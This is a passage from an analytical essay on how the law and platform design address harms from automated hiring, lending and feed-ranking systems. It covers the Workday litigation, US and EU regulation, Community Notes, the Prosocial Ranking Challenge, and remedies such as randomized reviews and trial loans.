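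A large number of rejections is also poor evidence of discrimination. According to testimony reported in Dayton's BIN 1340, applicants submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and received more than 27 million offers, so about 92% of applications would have failed even if every employer had chosen perfectly. If each application had an independent 8% chance, someone who sent 100 would receive no offer about once in 4,000 times. Mobley's record is unusual on that assumption, but applicants' real chances differ, and millions of people apply.

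The order defines the injury as losing the chance to compete on equal terms, not the job itself. An applicant who wants the court to stop the practice need not show that she was the best candidate or would have been hired. Hedden and Raghavan's point about shared algorithms, that the number of jobs is fixed, therefore does not defeat such a claim. Applicants who want money may still have to show that they were qualified.

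### The rulings of 2026 and who holds the evidence

Workday next argued that the federal age-discrimination law protects employees, but not applicants, from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts for other parts of the country had taken that view. On 6 March 2026 Judge Lin disagreed, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A higher court could still reverse her later, which would end the age claim regardless of the statistical evidence.

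On 22 June the judge ruled that the applicants could use California's discrimination law wherever they live, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood note in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that a vendor is directly liable under that law for what it does on an employer's behalf. The applicants therefore do not have to prove a case against each employer first. The judge also allowed a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through proxies such as medical leave.

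The ruling that best reveals the observation gap came on 29 May, when a magistrate judge decided what evidence the applicants could have. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that Workday did not have to hand over its bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday could tell the public that it tests for bias without losing this protection. It also did not have to produce its customers' applicant data, because it had no legal right to demand the data from them, although some of those customers had told the applicants to ask Workday.

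Applicants may not know which employers use Workday. In a *Notice of Tentative Ruling* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Lin accepted that publishing Workday's customer list could harm the company, so people joining the collective would have to type in employers' names themselves. These decisions protect ordinary legal and commercial interests, but together they make it hard for outsiders to assemble the records that would confirm or refute the claim.

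On 14 September the applicants asked to represent wider classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI assessed most of those people. It also says the applicants' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age because the data did not include it. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings.

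Workday also points out that the applicants describe the same silence and rejections from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a serious objection to relying on personal accounts, but much weaker evidence that the features have no effect. Most applications fail at any employer, and a difference in rejection rates would show only in data the applicants don't have. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

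In a separate lawsuit, job applicants allege that Eightfold AI compiled reports on them without their knowledge and ranked their "likelihood of success". They are suing under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets people see and dispute their credit reports. If the Act applies, they will not have to prove discrimination, and applicants could check a vendor's information about them before the next employer uses it.

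### State and European rules for hiring and credit software

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop pursuing disparate-impact cases, while New York and New Jersey strengthened their own rules, as Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* reports. The order does not stop private lawsuits such as Mobley's. California's regulations have covered automated hiring decisions since October 2025, and since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect.

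*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law that took effect on 1 October 2026 stops employers from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would require employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. Legislators postponed it, and HR Dive reported in March 2026 that it would take effect at the end of June.

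The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides responsibility in advance between the provider that develops a system and the organisation that uses it. It classes software that filters job applications or assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The provider of such software must manage risks, examine its training data for bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. It must also use data from its customers to monitor how the system performs after sale, which could reveal patterns across employers that no single employer can see. However, the Act does not require the provider to check whether the same person keeps being rejected.

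These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, partly because technical standards were not ready. In spring 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments both backed 2 December 2027 as the new date.

European data-protection law already applies to some scoring companies. It restricts important decisions that are fully automated, and SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, argued that only lenders made decisions. In December 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing a score is itself such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. The court was concerned that people would otherwise lack protection, because the bureau would deny deciding anything and the lender could not explain the score. Judge Lin's agent theory addresses the same problem under different law.

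### Credit without disparate-impact liability

American credit law has moved the other way. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule that removed disparate-impact liability from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. The rule took effect on 21 July.

Suppose a lender's model uses the average default rate at each applicant's former college, and this lowers approvals for Black borrowers. Under the old regulation, a challenger could show the gap, and the lender would then have to show a legitimate business need. The challenger could still win by showing that another practice would meet that need with less harm. Under the new regulation, a challenger must show that the lender treated people differently because of race, for example by choosing the college measure as a deliberate stand-in for it. A lender that never checked for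 the gap is now less likely to be held liable, at least under the regulation.

The Bureau argues that the Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics and does not mention effects. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims about housing partly because the housing law refers to effects. The Bureau also argues that disparate-impact liability pushes lenders to watch the racial balance of their loans. Opponents reply that congressional reports from the 1970s endorsed an effects test, that Regulation B recognised one from 1977, and that Congress amended the Act several times without removing it. They add that a requirement to prove intent works much better against a prejudiced loan officer than against a model with hundreds of inputs.

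The Bureau has the stronger argument from the text, but history favours its opponents. The Supreme Court has never decided the question for this Act, and courts no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an unclear law. A borrower could therefore ask a judge to disagree with the Bureau. However, the Act protects lenders who follow an official rule in good faith, so borrowers have less reason to bring such a case.

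Mortgages also fall under the housing law, so disparate-impact claims about them can continue. Some states have their own rules for other loans. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over a model that used college default rates in the way described above. A national lender may therefore still test its models to comply with the rules of a few states.

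The old rule would have done little about the lower precision of minority borrowers' scores. Blattner and Nelson's alternative models barely narrowed the gap in precision, so a borrower wrongly refused because of it would have struggled to point to a better practice. The repeal matters more where a lender could easily drop a harmful input or switch to an equally accurate model, because the lender now has less legal reason to look for such changes.

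### Meta, YouTube and TikTok

People harmed by a feed face a further obstacle in the United States, where Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. Lawyers for young users have therefore challenged design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. In a Los Angeles trial, a 20-year-old woman identified as K.G.M. said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that their designs had contributed to her depression and anxiety. The judge told jurors not to hold the companies liable for the content she saw.

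In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million in damages, half of them punitive. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta. Meta replied that teenage mental health is complex and that no single app can explain it. Google, which owns YouTube, said the case was based on a misunderstanding of YouTube, which it described as a streaming service and not a social network. The judge later denied the companies' requests to overturn the verdict, and Meta has appealed.

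The jurors had to decide only whether negligent design was a substantial factor in harming one person, so their verdict is compatible with small average effects on well-being and does not establish how many other users the apps have harmed. Thousands of people have filed similar claims, and each could need its own evidence about medical history, family life and use of the apps.

State governments do not have to prove one child's illness in this way. Many of them sued Meta under consumer-protection law, alleging that it had misled the public about safety and designed its apps to exploit young users. In August 2026 Meta agreed to a $17 billion settlement with 47 states that also sets terms for the design of its apps. At its 2025 rate, Meta takes in that much revenue in about a month, and its share of the Los Angeles award in about eleven minutes. The settlement avoided a trial, so it did not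 produce a court ruling on whether engagement ranking causes harm.

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to regulating total effects. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks their services create, including risks to mental health, children and public debate, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Act also lets approved researchers request internal data, which could make these harms easier to observe.

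In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and breached the Act. It cited infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised feed. It said that TikTok had not properly considered signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spent on the app at night, and that users could easily dismiss its screen-time reminders. TikTok called this description of its platform false and without merit. The Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta in July and against TikTok's "For You" feed in November. The companies can respond to the evidence or offer changes before any final decision.

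### What someone has to prove

The laws differ most in whether a challenger has to prove harm, and to whom.

| Law | Who is responsible | What the challenger must show |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Employer | No current audit, publication or notice |
| US employment law, disparate impact | Employer, and perhaps the vendor as its agent | A significant group disparity caused by a specific practice |
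| Regulation B since July 2026 | Lender | Different treatment because of a protected characteristic |
| EU AI Act, once its high-risk duties apply | Provider and user of the system | Failure to carry out a required duty |
| Negligence in California | Platform | Careless design that was a substantial factor in one person's injury |
| Digital Services Act | Very large platform | Inadequate assessment or reduction of a systemic risk |

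Rules that impose duties, such as those in the AI Act, are easier to enforce than laws that require proof of injury, because a regulator can see that a required document is missing without tracing the consequences. However, a company may comply by completing a careful assessment and still change very little. Laws based on injury avoid this problem, but the proof is often in records that the injured person cannot get.

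None of the American laws in the table recognises systemic rejection as an injury in itself. If the same model wrongly rejects someone at forty employers for a reason unrelated to race, sex, age or disability, every employer and the vendor may have acted lawfully. Creel and Hellman's objection to arbitrary exclusion across a whole sector therefore has no clear counterpart in American discrimination law. The Digital Services Act addresses the combined effects of many small decisions, but it covers online platforms and search engines, not employers or lenders.

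## Changes of objective and design that have been tested

Laws on hiring, credit and social media mostly require companies to avoid or document certain practices, and let them decide what to build instead. A company can change the objective its system optimises, the rule that turns scores into decisions, the model that produces the scores, or the group of people whose outcomes the system learns from. Researchers have tested such changes far more thoroughly on social media feeds than in hiring or lending.

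### Rewarding approval from people who usually disagree

Bridging-based ranking favours items that people on opposing sides approve of, whereas an engagement ranker can put a post at the top even if only one side is enthusiastic about it. *Bridging Systems* (2023) describes an early use of this on a discussion site called YourView, where participants earned credibility mainly when people who disagreed with them supported their comments.

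Perhaps the simplest way to favour items that different groups approve of, according to *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), is to rank each item by its lowest approval rate in any group. Suppose 90% of left-wing users and 20% of right-wing users approve of post A, while 50% and 48% approve of post B. If the groups are the same size, post A ranks higher on average approval, by 55% to 49%, but post B ranks higher on lowest approval, by 48% to 20%.

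The best-studied use is Community Notes on X. Contributors write notes that add context to misleading posts, and rate each other's notes as unhelpful (0), somewhat helpful (0.5) or helpful (1). X does not ask contributors about their politics. As *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains, the algorithm infers viewpoints from the way people vote, by fitting this formula to the ratings:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

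Here μ is a baseline, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater usually is, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. Suppose μ + *i*ᵤ is 0.5 for everyone, and raters have viewpoints of either +1 or −1. If one side rates a note 1 and the other rates it 0, *f*ₙ is 0.5 and *i*ₙ is zero. If both sides rate a note 1, *f*ₙ is zero and *i*ₙ is 0.5. X publishes a note only if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40 and *f*ₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, so it could publish only the note that both sides rated 1.

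Published community notes seem to reduce the spread of false information. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from 2023 and compared those that received a note with similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared. Reposts fell by 46.1% after a note appeared. Over a post's whole life the reduction was only 11.6%, which implies that about three-quarters of the reposts had come before the note. Other estimates vary widely. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) mentions a research team that first found an average reduction of 61% in the spread of misleading posts and later found no effect on engagement.

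Requiring agreement makes the system slow and leaves most notes unpublished. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that X publishes 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post, and that Meta's version publishes 6%. Part of the delay comes from caution about small numbers of ratings. X's formula treats each note as if it began with about nine ratings that show no helpfulness, so even the note that both sides rated 1 would need 36 ratings to reach 0.40. Laprevotte found that, of about 530,000 unpublished notes that met X's other main conditions, a third would have passed with more ratings like those they already had. But many notes receive no ratings after the first day.

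Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes that X has already published. In a replay of X's data, this rule would have added 35,945 notes, which raters judged about as good as those that only X's rule published. Notes that both rules accept would have appeared only 0.9 hours earlier at the median, so most of the delay would remain.

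Bridging may also change how contributors behave. X replaced a majority rule with the bridging formula on 28 February 2022. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, found that contributors then split less cleanly into two camps, although the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. The formula also settled the status of fewer notes than the majority rule would have. Other changes at the time, such as the growing number of contributors, may explain some of this. Independent evaluators rated notes written after the switch higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

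### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Community Notes attaches text to posts but does not change the order of the feed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of five new ranking designs on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US presidential election. The researchers chose three of the designs through a competition and added two of their own. A browser extension altered people's feeds on desktop computers. The table shows the effect of each design on affective polarization, in standard deviations.

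| Design | Change to the feed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | Not significant |
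| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics | −0.044 |

Across all five designs, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 points on the 100-point thermometer, partly because they rated their own party lower. The estimated effects of all five designs were in the same direction, but the experiment was too small to establish which one worked best.

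Diverse Approval is the closest of the five to bridging, but it is a weak test of the idea. Its scores were a language model's estimates of what an average Republican or Democrat would think, and the researchers did not systematically check those estimates against real people's views.

The experiment ran for six months, but the final survey came about three to four months after the feeds changed. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and qualified for the analysis, and 3,739 answered the final survey. People with altered and ordinary feeds dropped out at similar rates, so the comparison is probably fair, though those who stayed may differ from other users. The overall result on polarization is significant at the 5% level, which is modest evidence because the study had ten planned main outcomes.

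The altered feeds reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and increased it by 0.32 on X. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 standard deviations), mainly with the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes feeds. Well-being, knowledge of the news and support for partisan violence did not detectably change.

### Whether 0.03 standard deviations matters

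With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen person with an altered feed has about a 50.8% chance of being less polarized than a randomly chosen person with an ordinary one, compared with 50% if the feeds made no difference. That difference is too small to notice in a friend. But if polarization among 100 million users followed a bell curve and the whole curve shifted down by 0.027 standard deviations, the number of people more than two standard deviations above the old average would fall from about 2.28 million to 2.13 million.

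Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5 points to about two and a half years of rising polarization, or about 6% of the American increase since 1978. On their broader index, which also asks how comfortable people are with having friends in each party, the effect is only about 2.5% of the increase.

The effect might be larger if a platform adopted such a design for everyone. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own summary, gives three reasons. The extension could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Less polarized users share less polarizing material with their friends. Politicians and journalists would also have a reason to write differently. All three are plausible, but the experiment did not measure any of them, and writers might just learn which phrases the software rates as compassionate.

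A better reason to take the result seriously is that a platform can keep a ranking change in place for years. Brief exercises, such as a conversation or a quiz, reduce polarization by an average of 5.4 points, but the effect wears off. The ranking change's small effect would be worth having if it had no downside for users, but they also reported worse experiences, and that effect was of similar size. A platform would probably want to improve these designs before adopting one.

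### Surveys and return visits in place of clicks

Platforms have already partly moved away from ranking by clicks, for their own reasons. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which used surveys about individual posts. A platform shows a survey question to a small share of users, trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer, and adds the prediction to the ranking score. The predictions are rough, and one platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 with people's real answers.

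Facebook asks some viewers of its short videos, called Reels, how well a video matches their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that when the company's earlier rules identified a video as a match, they were right 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for a model trained on the survey answers. In a test on more than 10 million users, adding the model to the ranking system increased high survey ratings by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%.

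Users can also be asked how likely they are to come back for more posts like the one they have just seen. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues used predicted answers to this question to rank some videos higher and others lower on a large platform for 14 days. Visits per user rose by 0.03%, and reports of bad content fell by 1.36%. The researchers, who work at Meta, accept that such a short test cannot show whether users benefit in the long run.

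Improvements in quality can take months to increase engagement. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it was higher than the comparison group's. Facebook removed some quality measures from the feeds of a random group of users. They were more active than other users after a month but less active after two years.

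Surveys and return visits are better proxies than clicks for what a user values, but they are still proxies. A user can truthfully answer that she is very likely to return because she has a compulsive habit, or that hateful videos match her interests because she enjoys them. Neither question measures the effect on people outside the app, which bridging addresses better.

### A lottery near the cut-off

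The simplest remedy for repeated rejection in hiring is to change the decision rule without changing the model. In an unpublished paper that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, Kathleen Creel argues for selecting some applicants at random. She holds that people whom a shared system screens out everywhere could reasonably reject it if an alternative that imposed little burden would exclude fewer people.

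Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, add an argument from the philosopher John Broome. If two patients with equal claims need the same kidney, fairness requires giving them equal chances of getting it. Broome thinks it implausible that a patient with only a slightly weaker claim should have no chance, so he proposes a lottery weighted by the strength of each claim.

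The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a lottery can be very unfair. If one patient has a 99% chance of surviving with a donor kidney and another has a 1% chance, it would be wrong to let the second patient win it by luck. Jain and colleagues therefore limit the lottery to people near the cut-off. If 1,000 people apply for 250 interviews, the top 125 are guaranteed interviews, and the next 250 enter a weighted lottery for the remaining 125 interviews.

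In one simulation, a lottery of this kind lowered the expected quality of those selected by about 2%, and it cut the share of people rejected by every decision-maker by more than 20% when there were at least three. A second test used Swiss records from 2003 to identify people who would stay unemployed for at least a year. Choosing the top quarter by score was right about 63% of the time, and the lottery lowered that by 0.8 percentage points. Neither test involved a real employer.

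An employer could instead keep its normal selection and add a few random human reviews. Suppose an applicant faces five employers whose software rejects her, and each employer passes a rejected applicant to a recruiter with probability 0.1. If the draws are independent, her chance of at least one review is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

If the software vendor made a single draw and used it for all five employers, her chance of a review would stay at 10%. An employer that rejects 600 people would have 60 more applications to read, which would take five hours at five minutes each. If recruiters hired 5% of the people they reviewed this way, her chance of a job at one of the five would be only about 2.5%. Where the number of jobs is fixed, hiring her would mean not hiring another applicant.

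The main objection to random selection is that chance replaces merit. Hedden and Raghavan point out that better-qualified applicants have stronger claims to a job, and suggest that fairness may require hiring the best. They add that a random process can be further from the ideal than a fixed one. If two applicants deserved chances of 90% and 10%, giving the job to the stronger one would be closer to the ideal than tossing a coin.

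This objection is strong when scores are accurate and far apart, but much weaker near a cut-off, because the difference between 0.49 and 0.51 on a noisy test is hardly evidence of merit. The flat 10% review is therefore harder to defend as fair than a lottery near the cut-off, since it treats a score of 0.02 like one of 0.49. But no other applicant loses a review because of it, whereas the lottery takes a guaranteed interview from the person ranked 130th.

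### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Many different models can predict an outcome about equally well and still give different predictions for the same person. In their Swiss test, Jain and colleagues trained eleven versions of one type of model, each on a different random half of the training data, and used each version to select the top quarter of people. The versions agreed on who should fill about 68% of the places, while the rest depended on which half of the data the model was trained on.

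A company can use this freedom to look for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that serves its purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of applicants from groups A and B. One model approves 60% of group A and 42% of group B, a ratio of 70%. Another approves 56% and 46%, a ratio of 82%. Both approve the same number of people, and if the same number default, the lender loses nothing by switching. To find such a model, the lender trains many candidates, discards the inaccurate ones and picks the one with the smallest gap from the rest.

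The lender should then test the chosen model on new applicants, because a model picked from a large search may show a small gap between groups only by chance, as may have happened with pymetrics' retrained hiring models. The search is also limited to models that can be built from the available data, and Blattner and Nelson's alternative models hardly narrowed the gap in precision between groups.

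The parties can also disagree about what counts as equally accurate. The law firm Relman Colfax reviewed Upstart's lending model for several years and identified a version with smaller gaps for Black applicants. The review ended in 2024 without agreement on whether that version's accuracy was close enough to the original's. Even when a search finds an acceptable model with smaller gaps, the same people may still be rejected repeatedly.

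### Lending to people the model would refuse

A lender could learn which refusals were mistakes by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and seeing who repays. In the earlier example, the lender gains $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $6,000 on each default, so if 20% of these borrowers default, it loses an average of $400 per trial loan.

A sample of 100 loans would leave the lender unsure, because the 95% margin of error would run from about 12% to 28%, which includes the 14% break-even point. A sample of 400 would narrow the range to 16–24% and cost $160,000. The lender could recover that cost if the sample revealed an identifiable group whose default risk the model had overestimated. For example, lending to 1,000 refused applicants a year from a group with a true default rate of 10% would earn $300,000 a year. But the sample would need to include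 enough members of that group for the lender to identify it.

A lender can reduce the cost of trial loans by choosing applicants just beyond the cut-off. At a default rate of 16%, each loan loses only $120 on average. But these loans would reveal little about applicants with much higher predicted risk, for whom the model may be least reliable.

A random loan can also hurt the borrower, unlike a random review of a job application. If 20% of the sample default, those borrowers will have debts and damaged credit records that they would have avoided if the lender had refused them. Small loans and lenient terms would reduce this harm but make the results a poorer guide to ordinary loans.

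### Why a firm would pay for this

Facebook had a good reason to add surveys to its Reels ranking because engagement rose. Most of the other remedies offer much less to the firms that adopt them. An employer that adds random reviews pays for every extra application its recruiters read, while most of the benefit to a rejected applicant depends on other employers doing the same. A lender pays for trial loans that also give its competitors information.

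Randomly reviewing rejected applicants would let an employer estimate how many good ones its software turns away, and trial loans may help a lender find profitable customers. These benefits to the firm could justify a small experiment, but probably not one as large as society would want. If the law required every employer or lender to run such experiments, at least no firm would have to fear being the only one to pay for them.

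Companies can also overlook changes that would benefit them. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. YouTube's test would have looked like a failure at that point, and a feed that people come to like slowly might too.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge suggests that some platforms could make their feeds less divisive without users spending less time on them. Four of the five designs appeared to increase the time people spent on X. The fifth, Diverse Approval, which was the closest to bridging, significantly reduced it.
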